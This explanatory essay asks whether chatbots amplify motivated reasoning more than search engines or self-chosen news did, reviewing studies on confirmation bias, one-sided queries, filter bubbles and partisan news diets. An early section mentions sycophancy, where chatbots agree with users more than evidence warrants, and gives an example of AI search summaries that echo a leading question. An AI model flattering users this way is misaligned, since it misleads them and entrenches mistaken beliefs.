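# Do chatbots amplify motivated reasoning more than search engines did?

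## What would it mean for a tool to amplify motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only by the wish to be right. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by giving people evidence and observing what they do with it. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to find the evidence themselves. For about twenty-five years, their main tool for this was the search engine, which returns a ranked list of links to pages written by others. Since late 2022, many people have also taken their questions to chatbots, which are built on large language models and answer in their own prose. A chatbot's answers adapt to the person typing, which raises the concern that chatbots help people believe what they already wanted to believe more than search engines or self-chosen news did.

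Suppose a woman dislikes nuclear power and will soon vote on a reactor near her town. She types "nuclear energy dangers" into a search box, gets a page of links, reads two and skims a third. The next day she opens a chatbot, says the planned reactor worries her, and asks whether nuclear energy is really as safe as people claim. The chatbot answers in four paragraphs. She can object to one or ask for more about waste, and the next answer will respond to what she wrote.

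Bias can enter here through the question she asks, the answer she gets, and the weight she gives that answer. "Nuclear energy dangers" is a one-sided query, meaning a search term or prompt that presumes or favours one answer. Her message to the chatbot is longer and reveals more, including that she is worried. The extra length seems to be typical. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said queries in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. A longer question has more room for hints about the answer the user hopes for, but also for doubts and qualifications.

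At the answer stage, a search engine may favour pages that share the user's wording, and a chatbot may agree with the user more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford describes asking Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city and then whether it was a safe one. The AI summary for the "unsafe" question cited a ranking of Sheffield as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, which has no other major city. The summary for the "safe" question placed it among the safest major cities in the country. When Stafford posted this, other people tried the same searches and found no such difference. This one pair of searches illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

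In political psychology, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) lists similar stages: selective exposure to information, selective memory for it and selective evaluation of it. "Exposure" here covers both question and answer, which makes sense when a person picks a newspaper. With a search engine or chatbot, it helps to separate the two, because the user controls the question while the company that built the tool controls much of the answer. The stages can also offset each other, as when a loaded question gets a balanced reply.

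### Wanting a conclusion and merely expecting it

Later researchers usually start from the account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, rules and methods a person uses. People with accuracy goals favour the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with directional goals favour those most likely to give the result they want.

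Kunda also argues that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who wants to believe in her academic future may recall her successes more readily than her failures, then work out a theory of why her personality suits university. She feels objective because she does not notice that other things she knows could support the opposite case. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

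In Kunda's account, the supply of decent justifications limits wishful belief, and a tool could increase that supply. Without one, the student has to rely on her own memory and ingenuity. A search engine helps if she finds the right page and reads it. A chatbot can write a fluent case for almost any position on request, which would make wishful beliefs considerably easier to justify. It can also show her a strong argument against what she wants to believe, and Kunda notes that people often accept strong arguments for conclusions they dislike. The theory alone does not settle which of these happens more often.

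Accuracy goals can reduce bias, depending on when people adopt them. Kunda reviews experiments by Tetlock in which people reasoned more carefully if they learned, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Learning this after seeing the evidence, just before giving a judgment, made no difference.

Confirmation bias is broader than motivated reasoning. It is the tendency to seek, notice or trust evidence for an existing belief more than evidence against it, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, shows it in people with nothing at stake. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. The rule was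 "three numbers in increasing order". Many students guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up by two, and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules and so couldn't reveal the mistake. A set like 5, 6, 40 would have revealed it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first rule was wrong. In 18 of the 22 cases of a wrong first rule, the announced rule kept the idea behind the student's first set. In more than half the cases where a student heard that a rule was wrong, their next set still fitted it. Students held on to their ideas even though they had no emotional attachment to a rule such as numbers going up by two.

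Researchers define confirmation bias differently. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, class it as a type of motivated reasoning, while Stafford uses the term only for biased seeking and has another name for biased acceptance. The distinction between wanting a conclusion and expecting it still matters in practice. Someone who only expects it, like Wason's students, may just need a reminder to try the other kind of test, which a chatbot could provide by volunteering the opposing case. Someone who wants the conclusion may read the same case and try to refute it.

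Telling the two apart in an experiment is hard. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the whole body of research on motivated reasoning without any motives in it. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. The woman in the example may distrust a reassuring study because she wants reactors to be dangerous, or because everything she has read so far suggests that they are. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right if they record only her prior opinion.

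### How people weigh mixed evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), the best-known demonstration of biased weighing, Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of each. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Supporters reported that the reading had moved them 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against. The same evidence had apparently driven the two sides apart, which researchers call polarization.

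The finding about ratings has held up much better than the finding about attitudes. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern for both. They pointed out that the original study had no comparison group, because every student in 1979 had read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly gave participants different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents alike moved toward the evidence they received. The original also relied on students' own reports of how far their views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions directly, before and after, had found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, were slightly less categorical, concluding that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently.

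Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, shared the objection to self-reported change and still found some polarization. Their participants were told to be even-handed when reading arguments about affirmative action and gun control, but they still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, accepted those uncritically and argued against the rest. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they chose sources on their own side. Attitudes became more extreme mainly among people with strong prior views and people who knew a lot about politics. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on an argument that contradicts their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute it, and as a result judge it weaker. In a chat, the user can type the refutation and get a reply,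 which a page of links does not allow.

Perhaps the older experiments used topics that participants did not care about enough. *Confronting Core Issues*, a later experiment, tested this by identifying the political issue that mattered most to each participant and using the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against that person's position. Polarization appeared only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, and ordinary chatbots are seldom vitriolic. Given these experiments, a researcher comparing tools should expect people to rate evidence unevenly almost everywhere, but expect their attitudes to move further apart only among some people or under some conditions.

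### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest way to test whether chatbots amplify motivated reasoning more than search engines did is to randomly assign people from the same pool to use one or the other on the same topics. Without random assignment, differences between the people get mixed up with differences between the tools. For example, people who choose to ask a chatbot about nuclear power may be younger, more trusting of technology or less settled in their views than those who use a search engine.

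Suppose participants rate their support for nuclear power from 0 to 100, before and after using a tool. For each tool, take the average change among initial supporters and subtract the average change among initial opponents:

D = (change among supporters) − (change among opponents)

A positive D means that the sides moved apart, and a negative D means that they moved closer. Chatbots polarize more than search engines if D is larger in the chatbot group. Suppose supporters gain 4 points after using a chatbot and opponents lose 3, so D is 7. After using a search engine, supporters gain 6 and opponents lose 5, so D is 11. The chatbot pushed the sides apart, but less than search did. A study that compared the chatbot only with no tool would detect the chatbot's effect but miss that search had a larger one. If both sides gained 10 points from the chatbot, D would be zero, and the chatbot would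 have persuaded people without entrenching anyone.

The search group also helps control for regression to the mean. People who give extreme answers once tend to give somewhat milder ones the next time, whatever they did in between, so a fall in extremity after a chat is weak evidence on its own that the chat caused it.

Even a well-run comparison of chatbots with search engines can't show what caused a difference between them, because a chat differs from a page of links in content, length, tone and the effort it takes to use. To isolate the effect of agreeableness, researchers have to compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, but that experiment doesn't measure how either compares with search.

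Researchers also differ in what they measure. Some count one-sided queries, while others measure attitudes, certainty, trust in articles that oppose the participant's view, or what participants choose to do afterwards. These measures can give conflicting results within a single experiment. A person may ask a loaded question, get a balanced answer and end up more moderate, in which case the query suggests bias and the change in attitude suggests the reverse. Someone whose attitude already scores 95 out of 100 has little room to become more extreme but may have plenty of room to become more certain. Trust and attitude can also diverge because, as Guess and Coppock observe, people can update their beliefs on evidence that they rate as poor. Choices, such as how to vote on the reactor, depend on habit and practical drawbacks as well as belief, so they may not change when opinions do.

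Search engines have meanwhile become harder to define. Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links, and *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as merging into one product. ChatGPT often searches the web before answering. A chatbot that retrieves documents and writes its answer from them is doing conversational search, which Google and OpenAI both now offer. So the difference between a list of other people's pages and a composed reply matters more here than the difference between Google and OpenAI.

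Both ways of answering are very widely used. OpenAI's Adam Fry puts ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users and its search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). That fraction is uncertain, since OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and traffic data give a different picture (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Google's own chatbot app, Gemini, has passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). This merging of chatbots and search complicates experiments. If researchers send one group to a chatbot and the other to Google as it now stands, many people in the "search" group will also read an AI-written answer, so a small difference between the groups may mean only that both got much the same treatment.

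## Did search engines reinforce what people already believed?

In the 2010s, the best-known worry about search engines was the filter bubble, named in the title of a 2011 book by Eli Pariser. The claim is that an engine learns what people like from their past behaviour and picks results to match. A liberal and a conservative could type the same words into Google and get different pages without asking to. In an echo chamber, people themselves narrow what they see through the words they search for and the sites they visit. Either would leave partisans reading mostly their own side, so researchers can't tell which is at work just from a record of what people read. They also need to know what the engine displayed, and few had managed to record that.

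In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked survey participants to install a browser extension that saved the Google results appearing on their screens around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They also collected the participants' browsing histories. They scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did), and compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

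The news that Google showed the two groups differed by 0.062 points in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. The 2020 gap is roughly the distance between The New York Times and The Washington Post. The results they clicked differed by about 0.1 in both years. All the news they visited, by whatever route, differed by 0.206 in 2018 and 0.134 in 2020, more than three times the gap in what Google showed them each year.

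Once Robertson and colleagues accounted for participants' age, other characteristics and the words in their queries, the remaining difference in the results displayed was small and inconsistent. But strong Republicans still clicked on sites further to the right than independents did, while strong Democrats showed no comparable difference. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2023, reached the same conclusion with slightly smaller samples (275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University).

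This is the most direct test of the filter bubble in search, and it found little evidence of one. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people who let researchers watch them browse may not be typical. The scores were also assigned to whole sites, so an alarming article about reactors and a reassuring one get the same score if they appeared in the same newspaper.

If a Republican and a Democrat see different results because they typed different words, adjusting for queries removes that difference. This is appropriate when testing whether Google profiles its users. But users' beliefs may influence the words they type, in which case searching can reinforce those beliefs without any profiling, and the adjusted comparison could miss it.

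### The words people choose

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They argue that people tend to type search terms that presume what they already believe, and that engines designed for relevance return pages to match. Their opening example uses Google data from between the 2020 presidential election and the inauguration. People in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases about Biden. The correlation was 0.53, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

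Patterns across states may not hold for individuals, so the main evidence comes from experiments. In the first, by Leung and Urminsky, 768 participants rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine's effect on health and the future of gas prices, and wrote down the search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the slant of every term from 1 to 7, and any term not rated at the midpoint counted as one-sided. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of terms were one-sided, and participants' terms tended to lean toward what they already believed.

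The tendency was weak. Correlations between prior belief and the slant of the search terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so belief accounted for 2 to 6% of the variation in slant. The correlation was higher, at 0.34 (about 12% of the variation), when 713 other participants each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. People's beliefs may influence their search terms more when the question is their own.

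People might use different search terms in an experiment than at home, so Leung and Urminsky also examined the 73 caffeine-related terms that Google's advertising tool listed with at least 1,000 searches a month. Coders rated only 26% of these terms as one-sided, close to the 25% in the experiment.

### What one-sided terms do to beliefs

Older search engines could return one-sided pages for a one-sided query just by matching words, without any information about the user. Stafford explains that a page containing the phrase "health benefits" matches a search for the health benefits of coriander more closely than a page without the phrase.

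To measure what such lists do to beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants uploaded a screenshot of the results and then gave their opinion. The two groups differed on all six topics, always in the direction of the assigned term. Here are the figures for each topic, with those from the first experiment alongside:

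| Topic | One-sided terms | Correlation of prior belief with slant of term | Gap in beliefs after opposite terms (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

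Some of these gaps are very large for a single search. Leung and Urminsky checked whether an instruction to look up caffeine's benefits might itself hint at the answer. They told 251 other people that they were looking at results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the pages, rather than the wording of the task, changed people's beliefs in the main studies.

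The last column still overstates what happens in ordinary life, because it compares two groups in which everybody used a one-sided search term, and most people don't use one when left to themselves. For caffeine, a third group searched for both benefits and risks and ended at 4.43 on a seven-point scale, between 5.06 for those who searched for benefits and 3.51 for those who searched for risks. The difference between a balanced search and a one-sided one is therefore only about half the gap in the table.

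One further effect size in the paper looks like a misprint. In a study with 674 people, participants named a food or drink and wrote their own query, but the search page secretly returned Google's results for either its "health benefits" or its "health risks". Those who got the benefits rated the item 4.30 for healthiness, against 3.62 for those who got the risks. The paper gives Cohen's d as 1.97, which would make this the largest effect of all. But d can be worked out from the reported t value of 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom. For two groups of about equal size:

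d ≈ 2t / √df = (2 × 4.51) / √672 ≈ 0.35

The printed 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, since the difference of 0.68 points divided by 1.97 also gives 0.35. An effect of 0.35 is fairly small. Both groups rated their results as about equally useful and relevant, although the results didn't depend on what they typed. People don't seem to notice easily when a list of results covers only half of a subject.

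The effect can extend to behavior. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them pick an energy drink to take home. Among those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. The researchers chose the search terms here too, so the study shows how strongly results can influence people but not how the students would search on their own.

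### How much of a belief's survival is due to the search term

In one of the caffeine studies, Leung and Urminsky tested the steps together. They asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and what search term they would use. Half then searched Google with their own term, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated their beliefs again.

Among people who used their own term, those who started one point more favourable to caffeine ended 0.64 points more favourable on average. Among people who used the broad term, the figure was 0.55. Self-chosen terms therefore preserved more of the original disagreement. The difference was modest, at 0.09 between these two figures and 0.14 in the paper's own test (p = 0.029).

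Both slopes are below 1, so two people who began a point apart were, on average, closer together after searching, even when they chose their own search terms. Part of this is regression to the mean, but nothing here suggests that searching drove people apart. The measure D introduced earlier would be negative in both groups and somewhat less negative among people who chose their own terms. Self-chosen terms therefore slowed convergence, which is a milder effect than entrenchment.

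The study estimates that 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, passed through the slant of the search term. Coders' ratings of short phrases are imprecise, so the true share may be higher. Even so, people's earlier beliefs about caffeine persisted mostly for other reasons. They may have remembered earlier reading, or given more weight to the results they agreed with.

### Did people want to have their beliefs confirmed?

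In four of the studies, Leung and Urminsky asked participants why they had chosen their terms. Only 5 to 11% said they were looking for evidence to confirm what they believed. Leaving these people out made little difference. In the study where people chose their own food or drink, for example, the correlation between belief and slant fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

Taken at face value, this is confirmation bias without motivated reasoning, as with Wason's students and their number rules. Someone who has heard that coffee is bad for the heart types "coffee heart risk" because that is the idea in their head, and they would be just as content to learn that it was wrong. Such a term can also be sensible, because a person deciding whether to give up coffee has more use for a list of dangers than for a balanced essay.

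But self-reports capture only the motives that people notice and are willing to admit. If Kunda is right about the illusion of objectivity, people who wanted a particular conclusion would also say that they just wanted information, so the percentages could be low whether or not people had such motives. A better test would compare how slanted the search terms are among people who hold the same belief but have different stakes in it, such as heavy coffee drinkers and people who never drink coffee.

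The topics also matter, since few people have much invested in where gas prices are going. Leung and Urminsky say that motivated reasoning may limit the effect of broader results on politically polarized subjects, and in one study about age and mental ability they deliberately avoided mentioning President Biden. Their studies show that people can search in a biased way without caring about the answer, but the studies were mostly designed to exclude cases where people do care.

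### When the query comes from somebody else's claim

A query can also include an assumption that the user does not share. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested the common advice to look up a suspicious story before trusting it in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). Across five experiments, they gave Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether each was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

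Searching made false stories more believable. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true switched to "false". The increase in belief was about as large three to six months after publication, and for stories about COVID-19.

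Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are subjects on which a search engine has little credible material to return. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories, while reliable outlets often ignore those stories and fact-checks take days or never appear. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded people's Google results. Of the people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who saw a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People's own searches determined which sites they saw, so the comparison between these two groups was not random.

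The wording of the query mattered here too. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches with the word "famine" alone never returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that included "engineered famine" did.

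People whose ideology matched an article's slant were only slightly more likely to see unreliable search results, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the article's headline into the search engine. Searching also raised belief in true stories, particularly those from low-quality outlets. It seems to support whatever claim is in the query, regardless of whether the claim is true or the user wants it to be.

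At least one study found the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the content of false videos as less credible after searching the internet than straight after watching, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9. This may be because better material was easier to find. Stafford notes that technology companies intervened during the pandemic so that leading questions about vaccine safety would return balanced information. That can't be the whole explanation, because Aslett and colleagues found the usual increase in belief for pandemic stories in June 2020.

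### Slant that the engine adds

Search engines can also add a slant of their own to the one already in a query. White (2013), in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, studied yes-or-no health questions using a survey, human ratings of search results and a large set of search logs, and compared the answers with a consensus of physicians. Searchers favoured "yes" more often than the physicians' consensus warranted. The engine's results strongly favoured one answer, usually "yes", regardless of the truth. About half of the answers people settled on were wrong.

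A page that leans toward "yes" does damage, but it doesn't reinforce each person's belief, because it agrees with people who expected a yes and contradicts those who expected a no. Its effect on either group may be small. In a later study, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White found that searching changed people's prior beliefs only slightly, on questions such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz followed people's beliefs about medical treatments before, during and after a search. They found evidence of confirmation bias and of anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust it too little.

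For people with no settled view, an engine's slant can matter a great deal. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine called "Kadoodle", and some got rankings that put pages favouring one candidate at the top (Smithsonian Magazine, *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters*). *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, reports that across 4,556 people in the United States and India, biased rankings shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

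These percentages measure what the group calls vote manipulation power, the change in the proportion of people voting for the favoured candidate from before the search to after it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a later experiment from the same group, in which biased rankings alone produced a figure of 44.1%. Opinions of the favoured candidate hardly moved, but the average impression of the opponent fell from 7.07 to 4.42. With a direct answer in a box above the links, the figure was 48.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference, although people clicked on fewer results.

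Noticing bias in search results may not protect people from it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted their opinions further than everyone else. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't mean that noticing the bias strengthens its effect.

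These experiments, often cited in arguments about filter bubbles, show that a search ranking can change opinions. A filter bubble would also require rankings that favor each user's own side, and Robertson and colleagues found little of that in the pages Google showed to Republicans and Democrats. The experiments' participants were also undecided, so a ranking that won them over was persuading them rather than reinforcing an earlier preference.

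### What people do with the results

Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, ran a similar test at Delft University of Technology, mostly on people who already had an opinion. They asked 255 participants to prepare for a mock debate on either whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Each participant got a page of ten results. On some pages the top six supported the participant's view, on others they opposed it, and on the rest the two sides alternated.

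The ranking of results strongly influenced what participants clicked. When the page favoured their side, 72% of clicks went to results that agreed with them, compared with 60% on balanced pages and 28% when the page favoured the other side. In that last case, people also went further down the list, apparently looking for something they agreed with. The share of clicks on agreeing results was highest among participants with strong views and those who knew little about the topic.

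Attitudes did not follow the ranking of the search results. In every condition, between 62% and 65% of participants kept exactly the same attitude. Only 4% of those shown an opposing page switched sides, compared with 12% of those shown a supporting page, which is the reverse of what the search engine manipulation effect would predict. People who clicked on more results they agreed with changed less. Those who began with strong attitudes moved by only 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.79 for those with weak attitudes, though some of that difference comes from the limits of the scale.

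Clicking on results they agreed with probably didn't keep people's attitudes in place. The supporting page produced far more of these clicks than the opposing page did, but people who got the supporting page didn't end up firmer in their views. More likely, people who were never going to change their minds also preferred to click on what they agreed with. This reading is tentative because the study was exploratory, with no threshold for significance, and participants clicked on fewer than three results on average.

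Rieger and colleagues' findings conflict less with Epstein and Robertson's than they appear to. Rieger and colleagues suggest that opinions on debated topics often rest on moral values, whereas opinions of election candidates depend on less stable qualities. Only 13 of their undecided participants got a slanted page, far too few to confirm or refute an effect on undecided voters. Four of them adopted the view that dominated the page, and four adopted the other one.

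A bubble could also form more slowly, because search companies can treat clicks as a sign of satisfaction when they rank results. In the Delft experiment, people with a supporting page clicked mostly on the top results, just as they would if the ranking were excellent. An engine that learned from each person's clicks separately would come to favour that person's side, which is the filter bubble as Pariser described it. White suggests in *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* that an engine could instead pool clicks from all its users, so that the skew in their choices carries over into the ranking. The results would then tilt toward what most searchers already believe, and people in the minority would see less of their own side than before.

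## Did choosing one's own news entrench political views?

People often choose political news by its source, such as a channel, a newspaper or an account to follow. They usually know the source's political leaning in advance, so they can find views they agree with more easily than with a search engine. Psychologists call this habit selective exposure and have studied it since the 1950s.

In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion and then choose what to read from a short list, half of which supports their view. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose a speech to hear. Most picked the one that agreed with them. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for agreeable material was 0.36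 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For someone choosing between two articles, that means odds of 1.92 to 1 in favor of the agreeable one, or about two agreeable choices in every three.

The preference varied a lot with the subject and the situation:

| Situation | Preference for agreeable material (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Religion and values | 0.48 |
| Political issues | 0.46 |
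| Business and organizational decisions | 0.20 |
| Participants with low confidence | 0.45 |
| Participants with high confidence | 0.23 |
| Articles from people without expertise | 0.00 |
| Opposing material more useful for the task | −0.39 |

The negative figure means people preferred the opposing material. People do look at the other side when they have a use for it. In one of these experiments, participants expected to debate the issue and wanted to prepare their replies. However, the figure comes from only 11 groups of participants, and people can read an argument to rebut it without being open to it.

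The most confident people favored agreeable articles least. If people chose such articles only because they expected them to be right, the most confident should have favored them most. The result fits better with people wanting a particular conclusion, and protecting views they feel unable to defend. The evidence is indirect, because some of the studies did not ask participants how sure they were of the view itself, but measured their anxiety or mood, or told them how good their judgment was.

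### How partisan are real news diets?

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories with university students, and half the results date from 1981 or earlier. Participants also had to choose something from the list, while people at home can ignore politics altogether. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) looked at what Americans read online. Most people, whatever their politics, had fairly moderate news diets. The ranges of Democrats' and Republicans' diets overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

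Other researchers have found more separation. Pew Research Center reported that around the 2020 election, about a quarter of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats consistently turned only to outlets with like-minded audiences. *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, a Journal of Politics study of about 1,000 Americans' browsing in 2016, found far more partisan reading than earlier work had implied.

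Part of the difficulty is that most researchers score the slant of whole outlets, as Robertson and colleagues did in their study of Google. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues instead trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score about a million political articles from 2019 individually. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. For example, a Democrat and a Republican can both read The New York Times but follow different columnists.

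On Facebook, the articles that Republicans and Democrats read differed in average slant by 89% of the distance between a typical New York Times article and a typical Fox News one. Scoring whole outlets rather than individual articles would have hidden about a third of this gap. Most of the gap was already present in the articles that appeared in people's feeds. People's reading was almost as partisan when they went straight to an outlet's homepage, because they had picked the outlet.

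### What happens when people's news changes

People who read partisan news tend to hold partisan views. In *News media impact on sociopolitical attitudes*, Earle and Hodson surveyed 484 people three times and found that exposure to right-leaning news predicted more right-leaning positions three months later, even after statistical adjustments. This suggests that the news shifted people's views, but people who were already moving to the right may have started watching right-wing news as a result. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing only the news people get.

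*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment. Outside academics worked on it with researchers at Facebook's owner, Meta, but had the final say over the analysis. In ordinary use, the median American user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

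Seeing less from their own side hardly changed participants' attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues chose eight measures in advance, including hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight. The remaining estimate, 0.056, suggested more partisan votes and candidate ratings among people who saw less from their own side, but it was not statistically significant. In related experiments from the same collaboration, removing reshared posts or showing posts in chronological order didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

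One reason may be that the change in political content was small. Explicitly political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, so about 18 would be political, with perhaps ten of those from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes only three or four posts. The volunteers also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts that remained. Nyhan and colleagues thought it unethical to increase like-minded content, so they tested whether seeing less of it depolarizes people, but not whether seeing more of it polarizes them.

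Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, added news to people's feeds. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, Levy offered a random third subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, offered another third conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and offered the rest nothing. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one, without payment, and many then visited the websites of outlets they disagreed with.

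Two months later, 17,635 of them answered a second survey. People offered outlets from the other side were less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own side, by 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 among those who subscribed. On a 100-point scale of warmth, subscribing narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about one point. That gap had grown by between 3.8 and 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016. Opinions on issues and politicians did not measurably change. Levy found that Facebook showed people substantially fewer posts from their new opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. The effect might have been larger if it had shown them as many of each.

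Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested much heavier exposure to opposing news. They used television viewing records to find regular Fox News viewers. These viewers reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of the 763 viewers received $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month, and that they watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. The paid viewers learned a substantial amount about the topics CNN covered, and their attitudes on those topics became more moderate.

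Broockman and Kalla's explanation involves what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks reporting or leaving out information depending on whether it helps their side. Some Fox viewers may therefore have held their views because they had not heard certain facts, not because they had heard and dismissed them. However, it took money and regular quizzes to get them to watch CNN. Nobody paid CNN viewers to watch Fox, so the result may not hold in the other direction.

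### Do people reject evidence from the other side?

Motivated reasoning seems to predict the opposite of what happened to the Fox viewers. People who meet an unwelcome argument may argue against it in their heads and end up more convinced of their original view, which researchers call a backfire effect. Early survey experiments appeared to show this with factual corrections, such as telling people that Saddam Hussein did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two later studies failed to replicate those findings, according to *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018).

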